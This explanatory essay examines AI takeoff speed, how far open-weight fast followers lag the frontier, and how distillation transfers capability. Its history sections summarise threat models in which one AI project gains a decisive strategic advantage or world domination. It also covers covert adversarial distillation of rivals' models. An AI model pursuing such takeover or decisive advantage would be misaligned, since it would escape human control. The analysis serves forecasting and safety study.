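# Open-weight releases, fast followers and the shape of AI takeoff

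## What would it mean for followers to change the shape of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Nobody knows how long it would last, or whether one developer would finish far ahead of the others or many would advance together. The second question matters more now that developers behind the best laboratory can sometimes reach its level within months, and some of them then release their model weights for anyone to download.

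A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Its developer often keeps the training data and code private, so outsiders can run and modify the model but not rebuild it from scratch. A closed model stays with its developer or the developer's partners, and outsiders can use it only through their services. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once its weights are on the internet.

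The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached, and the leader is the developer or country that has reached it. The public frontier, which counts only released models, can be lower than the internal one because laboratories test models before releasing them and never release some. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a given level within months of the leader. Many fast followers publish their weights, but a company can be a fast follower without publishing anything.

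DeepSeek-R1 is the standard example of fast following. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a closed model that worked through problems at length before answering, and released the full version that December. On January 20, 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on common tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper describing the method, but not the training data. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's preview and less than seven weeks after the full release.

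### Three things that "takeoff speed" runs together

People usually ask whether takeoff will be fast or slow, which combines at least three questions. The first is about continuity over time, or whether frontier capability climbs steadily or jumps. The second is about continuity across actors, or whether many developers have similar capabilities on any given date or one is far ahead of the rest. The third is about overall pace, or how long the whole takeoff lasts.

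Steady AI progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to need about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. This would be the fastest economic change in history, even though the forecast includes no sudden jumps.

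An invented example with two developers, Alder (the leader) and Birch (the follower), shows that all three properties can vary independently. Each developer has a score on a made-up scale where 100 means matching human experts and 200 means far exceeding them. Takeoff is Alder's climb from 100 to 200.

| What changes | Alder's climb | Birch's distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting case) | 5 points a month for 20 months | 20 points |
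| Continuity over time | No gain for 19 months, then 100 points in the 20th | 20 points |
| Continuity across actors | 5 points a month for 20 months | 80 points |
| Overall pace | 20 points a month for 5 months | 20 points |

In the case with the jump, Alder's breakthrough would leave Birch further behind if Alder kept it secret. If Alder published it and Birch could use it straight away, both would jump together and Birch would stay 20 points back. The gap after a jump at the frontier therefore depends on whether, and how soon, followers can use the discovery.

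### Lag and capability gap

We can measure how far Birch is behind Alder in time or in capability. The lag is the time between when the leader reaches a level and when the follower reaches it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them on a given date. In the starting case, Birch's gap is 20 points and Alder gains 5 points a month, so Birch's lag is four months.

In the case where only the pace changes, Alder gains 20 points a month, so a 20-point gap corresponds to a lag of one month. If Birch had kept its old lag of four months, it would have been 80 points behind. Birch would then have kept up as measured by the lag, but fallen far behind as measured by the gap in points.

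The general relation is simple. Write L(t) for the leader's capability at time t, and suppose the follower retraces the same path after a lag of τ. The follower's capability is then L(t − τ), and

gap = L(t) − L(t − τ) ≈ τ × (the leader's rate of progress).

The approximation holds when the rate of progress changes little during the lag. For a fixed lag, doubling the rate doubles the gap. If the climb from 20% to 100% of jobs in Davidson's forecast were spread evenly over three years, a developer four months behind would trail by about nine percentage points of the world's work. If the same climb took thirty years, that developer would trail by less than one point.

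A lag also depends less on the choice of scale than a capability gap does. A gap of 20 points means something only relative to a scale that somebody chose, while measuring a lag requires only two dates and agreement that both developers reached the same level. This is one reason people who measure followers like to report lags. But a lag in months is a poor guide to power, because what a developer can do with its advantage on a given day depends on the capability gap.

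The lead is the lag measured from the leader's side. It is the time a follower would take to reach the leader's current level if the follower kept its pace. In the starting case, Alder's lead is four months.

### Where the question came from

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving itself. They agreed that machine intelligence would matter enormously.

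Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its tools for making tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced hardly anyone. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

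Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap is wider when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when information leaks and when competitors share standards, which help them use what leaks. In Hanson's account, the transitions to farming and industry produced much less unequal outcomes than some earlier transitions, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Downloadable weights leak a finished model about as completely as possible, so on this view they should narrow the gap between developers.

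Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on the list mattered, but he thought recursion mattered most. An AI can produce a better AI, so an early advantage can compound. He also distinguished three kinds of technological terrain. On smooth ground, nobody takes everything, even if everyone hoards their discoveries. On somewhat steep ground, a hoarder can pull ahead and dominate, while developers that share stay close to each other. Where there are cliffs, or where progress is hard to share, one developer can make the next discovery and break away even if everyone has shared all their earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged on the somewhat steep ground and AI among the cliffs. The distinction is useful for thinking about followers because sharing decides the outcome only on the somewhat steep ground.

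Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI would be hard to share, pointing to the field as it stood in 2008, when every project had its own design and no program could use what another had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies tend to start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on standards. On this narrow point, developments since then have favored Hanson. Most leading language models are now based on the transformer, and a developer can train its model on the written answers of another developer's model. Directly merging what two language models know has been slower to arrive. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, suggested that this is because the models were trained on nearly the same text, so merging them would add little.

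By the end, Hanson thought their main disagreement was over how many powerful insights into the design of minds remained to be found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was far too little for one project to overtake the world. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

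Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than to argue that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. Developers could stay level with each other while the whole field pulled far ahead of everyone else. He also described a scenario in which a state becomes the first to run researchers as software, one day before anybody else. Given advanced nanotechnology, he supposed, those researchers might be running at a million times human speed within two hours, and the remaining 22 hours would then hold about 2,500 years of thinking. The scenario is extreme and rests on technology that may never exist, but it shows that a tiny lag can go with a huge capability gap.

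*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) treats the dispute as a comparison between how long takeoff lasts and how far ahead the frontrunner is. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once. History offers some idea of typical leads. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and a lead that long would outlast a one-year takeoff but not a twenty-year one.

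Bostrom feared a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. He thought the danger grew after what he called the crossover, when a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) inferred that the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the system until the crossover, since most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world.

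Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the same discussion, considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. He calculated that a thousandfold rise in its productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and that a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

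Four years later, Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that the surprise was unlikely, because somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first, and that version will already change the world. Slow takeoff, in this sense, means that AI has large effects sooner. Christiano's test for it, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is whether the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown around 3% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

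However, the vocabulary of takeoff can conflate speed with concentration. In the abstract of the 2018 essay, Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration, as though sudden progress had to be concentrated and gradual progress widespread. The growth test has no condition about developers, so one company could in principle produce the whole of the first doubling.

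Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had often heard people reason that a single dominant project is unlikely because sudden jumps in capability are unlikely. His post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues from historical cases that this conclusion doesn't follow. Months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he conceded that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw. The logical point still holds, since Alder can improve smoothly while Birch is 80 points behind, though this doesn't establish how likely such a gap is.

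### Three claims about followers

Close followers might change takeoff in three ways, and a person could believe any one of them without believing the others.

The most familiar claim is that followers even out capability across actors. Copying a known result usually takes far fewer resources than finding it, so whatever the leader learns should soon turn up in rival models. But if progress accelerates, the capability gap can widen even if followers fall no further behind in time.

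Another claim is that followers speed up the whole field, including the frontier. When more developers work near the frontier, more people run experiments and publish methods, and the leader has reason to hurry because rivals are close behind. But followers may spend most of their effort repeating what the leader has already done, and easy copying makes it less profitable to fund the next discovery.

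Another claim is that followers leave no leader able to slow down. Some people want leading developers to deliberately go slower so that safety work can keep up. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes gradual takeoff as offering many chances to influence events but "no real locus of control", except for a few governments and perhaps the largest companies. The argument for this claim is that a leader four months ahead can stop for only four months before someone catches up. Bostrom also worried about this kind of competitive pressure in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. However, followers who depend on the leader's methods and outputs may slow down when the leader does, which would make the lead last longer than four months.

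## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models and fast followers?

Alder's four-month lead over Birch was only an example, but several real estimates are close to it. According to published figures for 2026, the best open-weight models are one to ten months behind the best closed ones. Most of that spread comes from differences in what people tested and how they calculated the lag. None of the figures covers models that laboratories have not released.

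### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to find the date on which a closed model first reached the follower's score and count the days from then to the follower's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for major open-weight releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release.

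By December 3 the same model was 93 days behind. Neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed, but 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 now had the highest score of any closed model, 368, which left a capability gap of 31 points.

A follower's lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, so its average lag is longer than its lag at release. Suppose a follower is 64 days behind at each release and releases a new model every 90 days. Its lag climbs from 64 days to 154 before each drop, and averages 109. An analyst could correctly report that this follower is about two months behind, using the lag at release, or nearly four, using the average.

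By Raschka's figures, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model as of December 2026.

### The main estimates

The longest series comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. A statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, adds estimates for particular skills.

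Two government bodies do their own testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Chinese company released that June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared both models with earlier closed ones on hacking tasks, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

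Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures a model by task length, or how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
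| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | Five areas, some tests unpublished | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI | Hacking skills | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Task length | September 2026 edition | About 4.4 |
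| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 |

The four-month figure for early 2026 is based on a lenient test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark scores many times, recomputed the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

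The capability gap also suggests that four months is an underestimate. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

The seven-month average for Chinese models comes from a similar day-by-day count, but Epoch AI used a narrower margin for treating two models as equal, one ECI point. The average also includes the 14 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. For part of that time, Meta's models kept the open-weight lag shorter than the Chinese lag. The two comparisons have since become almost the same, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

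Epoch AI's data also cover closed followers. Meta's Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, has an ECI of 155.1. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released on February 5, has an ECI of 155.3, so Meta was about two months behind. That is less than the average lag for open-weight models in the same period, though a lag measured at release always looks shorter than an average.

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

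DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind the frontier, depending on the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI tested it on a set of benchmarks fixed in advance, including some that developers could not have practiced on, and found it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

V4 Pro came much closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public test than on an unpublished one. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro answered 90% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

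Some of this is simple saturation. When two models score 97% and 100% on a mathematics test, as these two did on one of them, the test has no room left to show how far apart they are. CAISI deals with this by estimating a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that

chance of success = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Solving an easy task then raises a model's estimate very little, and solving a hard one raises it a lot. On the scale that CAISI reports, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds.

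But saturation probably isn't the only cause, because the same pattern appears across a wider set of benchmarks. In 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. The gap is probably larger on private tests because developers tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on similar problems, and followers do so more than leaders. Epoch AI cites this as one reason its own estimate may be too low.

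The private figures may be unreliable too, for two reasons that would make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, private testers often use outside hosting companies instead of the Chinese developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the tests that count as private. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months.

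GLM-5.2 and its successor followed a similar pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both at most two months old. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. When Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks two months later, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

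Even analysts who use only public tests can disagree because they weight the tests differently. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indexes just after Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Scores rarely match exactly, so each range runs from the closed model that scored just above Kimi K3 to the one just below it. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Moonshot is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability, which seems fair.

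Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. On AISI's 70 short hacking problems, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

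Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on the same network but was still far from the frontier. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20.

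For questions about takeoff, the private tests and the long tasks deserve more weight than the public indexes, because an AI that speeds up research has to work for a long time on problems that nobody has turned into a benchmark. A lag of six to ten months is therefore a better guess for mid-2026 than three or four. The December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a public index, so it doesn't show that this longer lag has gone away.

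### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that followers catch up twice as fast in each new era. They divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era that began with OpenAI's o1, and an agentic era in which models carry out long tasks on a computer. For each era, they picked benchmarks typical of the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that started the era.

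In the early scaling era, the model to match was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B matched it in July 2024, almost 17 months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers and almost 20 months after it launched ChatGPT. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after about six months.

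Whether the lag has halved depends on which model it is measured from. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to half, but a drop from 8.5 to 6 is less than a third. Cloutier and colleagues date the agentic era from Opus 4.5 because it was the first agent people found reliable, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests.

The lag in the reasoning era is even more sensitive to such choices. Raschka counts R1's 130 days from the preview of o1, while counting from the full release would give less than seven weeks. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 was still 12.1 points short, so they count until DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, which makes the lag eight and a half months. Three eras also give only two ratios to compare, which is very little to base a trend on.

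Epoch AI's results best fit a roughly constant lag. It found a lag of 3.5 months for the period up to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, when a lag that halved with each era should have been much shorter. The difference isn't good evidence of an increase, because the earlier figure has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI changed its method in between. The capability gap barely moved, from 7 ECI points to 8.

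Both findings could still be right. Each of the three eras starts with a leap by a leading laboratory, so Cloutier and colleagues measure how quickly followers catch up after a leap, while Epoch AI's average also includes periods of slow progress. The frontier rose slowly in 2024 because OpenAI worked on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, which gave followers time to catch up. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B was about even with the best closed model for several weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Such slow periods have become rarer. Leading laboratories released a new model every 213 days on average in the early scaling era, and OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days in the agentic era. Followers may catch up after each leap sooner than they used to and still be about as far behind on an average day.

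Other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking, while the 2026 models were four to seven months behind. But at the time of that comparison, no open-weight model had matched the large jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

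Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are gaining on closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. Its other figures confirm that these doubling times are not swapped. If closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models do, which is the ratio Mozilla gives. With a doubling time of 3.9 months, the ratio would be about 2.2. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is uncertain, because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's analysis, and the trend lines that scaling01 fitted to the ECI never meet.

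All of these measure past gaps, so estimating the leader's current lead requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the ECI trends and predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Moonshot may have done so after only seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. However, the forecast was about the ECI, on which Kimi K3 had looked much weaker than on the Artificial Analysis index that scaling01 also tried.

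### Models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate above measures the lag from when outsiders first get access to a closed model, and by then its developer has often had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the public could use the related model Fable 5.

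It also isn't always clear which date counts as a model's release, and the choice can change the lag behind that model by months. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by February 24, and selected partners got it on April 7. The Information reported that OpenAI also planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first.

Followers also wait before publishing, so what matters is the difference between the two delays:

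internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level and was released 175 days after it. If Anthropic had Fable 5 for 114 days before releasing it, and Amazon held Ergo for 30 days (an invented figure), then Amazon was 259 days behind, or about eight and a half months rather than six.

The same two delays would add almost three months to each of the other estimates. Epoch AI's four months would become about seven, CAISI's eight about eleven, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be six months behind instead of three. These figures are illustrations, because the 114 days rest on a guess about when training ended and few followers say how long they hold a finished model. Followers' delays may also be growing. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. If followers and leaders waited equally long, the correction would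 be zero.

Changes in these delays can also create a false trend. If leaders hold their models back two months longer, the public lag shrinks by two months even though followers have not improved. scaling01 suspected that this explained much of Kimi K3's apparent success, and predicted that talk of catching up would end once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that September and, on Raschka's index, Moonshot matched it nine weeks later. Cloutier and colleagues also point out that long delays are not new, since GPT-4's was almost twice as long as the one they estimate for Mythos. So longer delays at the leading laboratories probably don't explain the faster catch-up they report.

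But release delays at the frontier may be getting longer again. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same month, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not intend to release. A model like that has no public score, so the data can't show when a follower has matched it, and the correction has no fixed size.

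By November the gap had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Anonymous accounts like these can't be used to estimate the gap in months, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

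These models may be unusually strong in mathematics, so the proofs don't show how far ahead they are in general. But the proofs do make it unlikely that the public frontier is close to the internal one. The published lags are therefore best read as minimum distances between followers and the internal frontier, unless followers are also holding back comparable models, which nobody has reported.

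## How does distillation pass capability from a leader to a follower?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Outsiders cannot copy a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, but once the laboratory sells access, anyone with an account can collect the model's answers and train a student on them.

Companies often distill their own models, mostly to make smaller ones that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, calls this authorized distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). What it calls adversarial distillation usually means training on another company's model covertly and against that company's terms of use. The main technical difference is that a company can look inside its own model, while a rival sees only the model's outputs.

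### From the teacher's answers to the student's weights

Suppose Birch, the invented follower, wants a model that fixes software bugs as well as Alder's does. Birch chooses prompts, such as thousands of pieces of broken code, sends them to Alder's model, and stores the answers with as much of the written reasoning as it can get. It then filters out bad answers, for example by running the repaired code to see whether it works, and trains its own model to predict the rest. Birch's model must already have gone through pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting huge amounts of text.

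A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%.

Write yₜ for the token at position t in the teacher's answer, cₜ for the prompt plus everything before that position, and S for the student's probabilities. If Birch has only the teacher's text, it trains the student to minimize

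text loss = −Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ).

If the student gives Canberra a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.11.

If Birch can also see the teacher's probabilities, T, it can minimize

probability loss = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) log [T(v | cₜ) / S(v | cₜ)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The student then also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Toronto, which the single word "Canberra" can't show.

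Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed services don't reveal enough for the second method. To use it, Birch would have to own the teacher or download its weights. Training on text needs only an account. If the answers are random samples from the teacher's own probabilities, the text loss equals the probability loss on average, plus a constant that the student can't affect, so both methods train the student to match the same probabilities. Birch can therefore partly make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

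### When the teacher grades the student's own attempts

With both of these losses, the student practices only on text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice in recovering from them. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then gives its own probability for each token the student chose, and training minimizes

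on-policy loss = Σₜ log [S(yₜ | cₜ) / T(yₜ | cₜ)],

averaged over answers y that the student wrote. If the student gives 50% to a wrong step that the teacher puts at 1%, that step adds log 50, or about 3.9. Researchers call this average the reverse KL divergence, because the student and teacher have swapped places in the formula.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, gets a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. One score for a long attempt gives little information about which step went wrong, whereas in distillation the teacher's probabilities guide the student at every token. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba reported that on-policy distillation for its Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and produced better results.

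Several developers now use distillation to combine skills. To build V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain, then distilled the experts into one model. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same developer. So the distillation mentioned in a Chinese company's technical report often doesn't involve an American model.

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's own text. A closed service normally won't return those probabilities, so a rival needs a substitute. The Frontier Model Forum describes training a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarding the student for answers that the third model can't distinguish from the teacher's. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) tries to make on-policy learning more effective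 for developers who can only send the teacher queries. A follower can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work in words or points, but it pays for every grade.

### What students have gained

DeepSeek released a set of small student models along with R1 in January 2025. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples averaging some 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in all. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the Qwen students' scores on AIME, a competition for strong high school mathematicians, and MATH, a larger collection of mostly easier competition problems.

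| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept most of R1's score on MATH but not on the table's other benchmarks. It solved well under half as many AIME problems as the largest student, and on GPQA it scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small student can learn to work through familiar kinds of problem, but it has less room for specialist knowledge and fails more often when a problem is hard. Some of the drop in scores at smaller sizes has nothing to do with distillation, because small models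 score worse however they learn, and the table has no scores from before the training for comparison.

Ho says these students had access to R1's probabilities, while Hugging Face says they were simply trained on R1's text. Hugging Face is probably right, since the 800,000 written examples are the kind of data that text training needs. If so, the result is more relevant to closed models, because a rival with an account could in principle collect the same kind of data from one.

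Newer experiments with closed teachers give much less even results. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student scored under 1% before training, 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning. On MATH, it scored 1% before training, 11% after training on questions and answers alone, and only 12% to 16% after training on the reasoning.

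On easy problems, the reasoning clearly helped far more than the answers did, though part of that gain may come from learning to write out any working at all. On MATH, the Llama student did far worse than R1's smallest student, which has half as many parameters. The Llama student's teachers were newer than R1, so a newer teacher evidently isn't enough. What the student knew beforehand and how much text it trained on probably matter more.

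### How much compute does distillation save?

Ho asked whether distillation could make up for having roughly a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute, as many Chinese and open-model developers do. He concluded that it might make a follower's compute go several times further, but called the evidence patchy.

On GPQA, the models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute, and on MATH they matched models that had used more than a hundred times as much. Ho distrusted such a large difference between two benchmarks, so he looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. But its developers also used other methods, so Ho treated sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times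 fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

These comparisons measure different savings. Olmo 3 used less training data and the mini models have fewer parameters, and neither saving is easy to convert into compute. The mini models also do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

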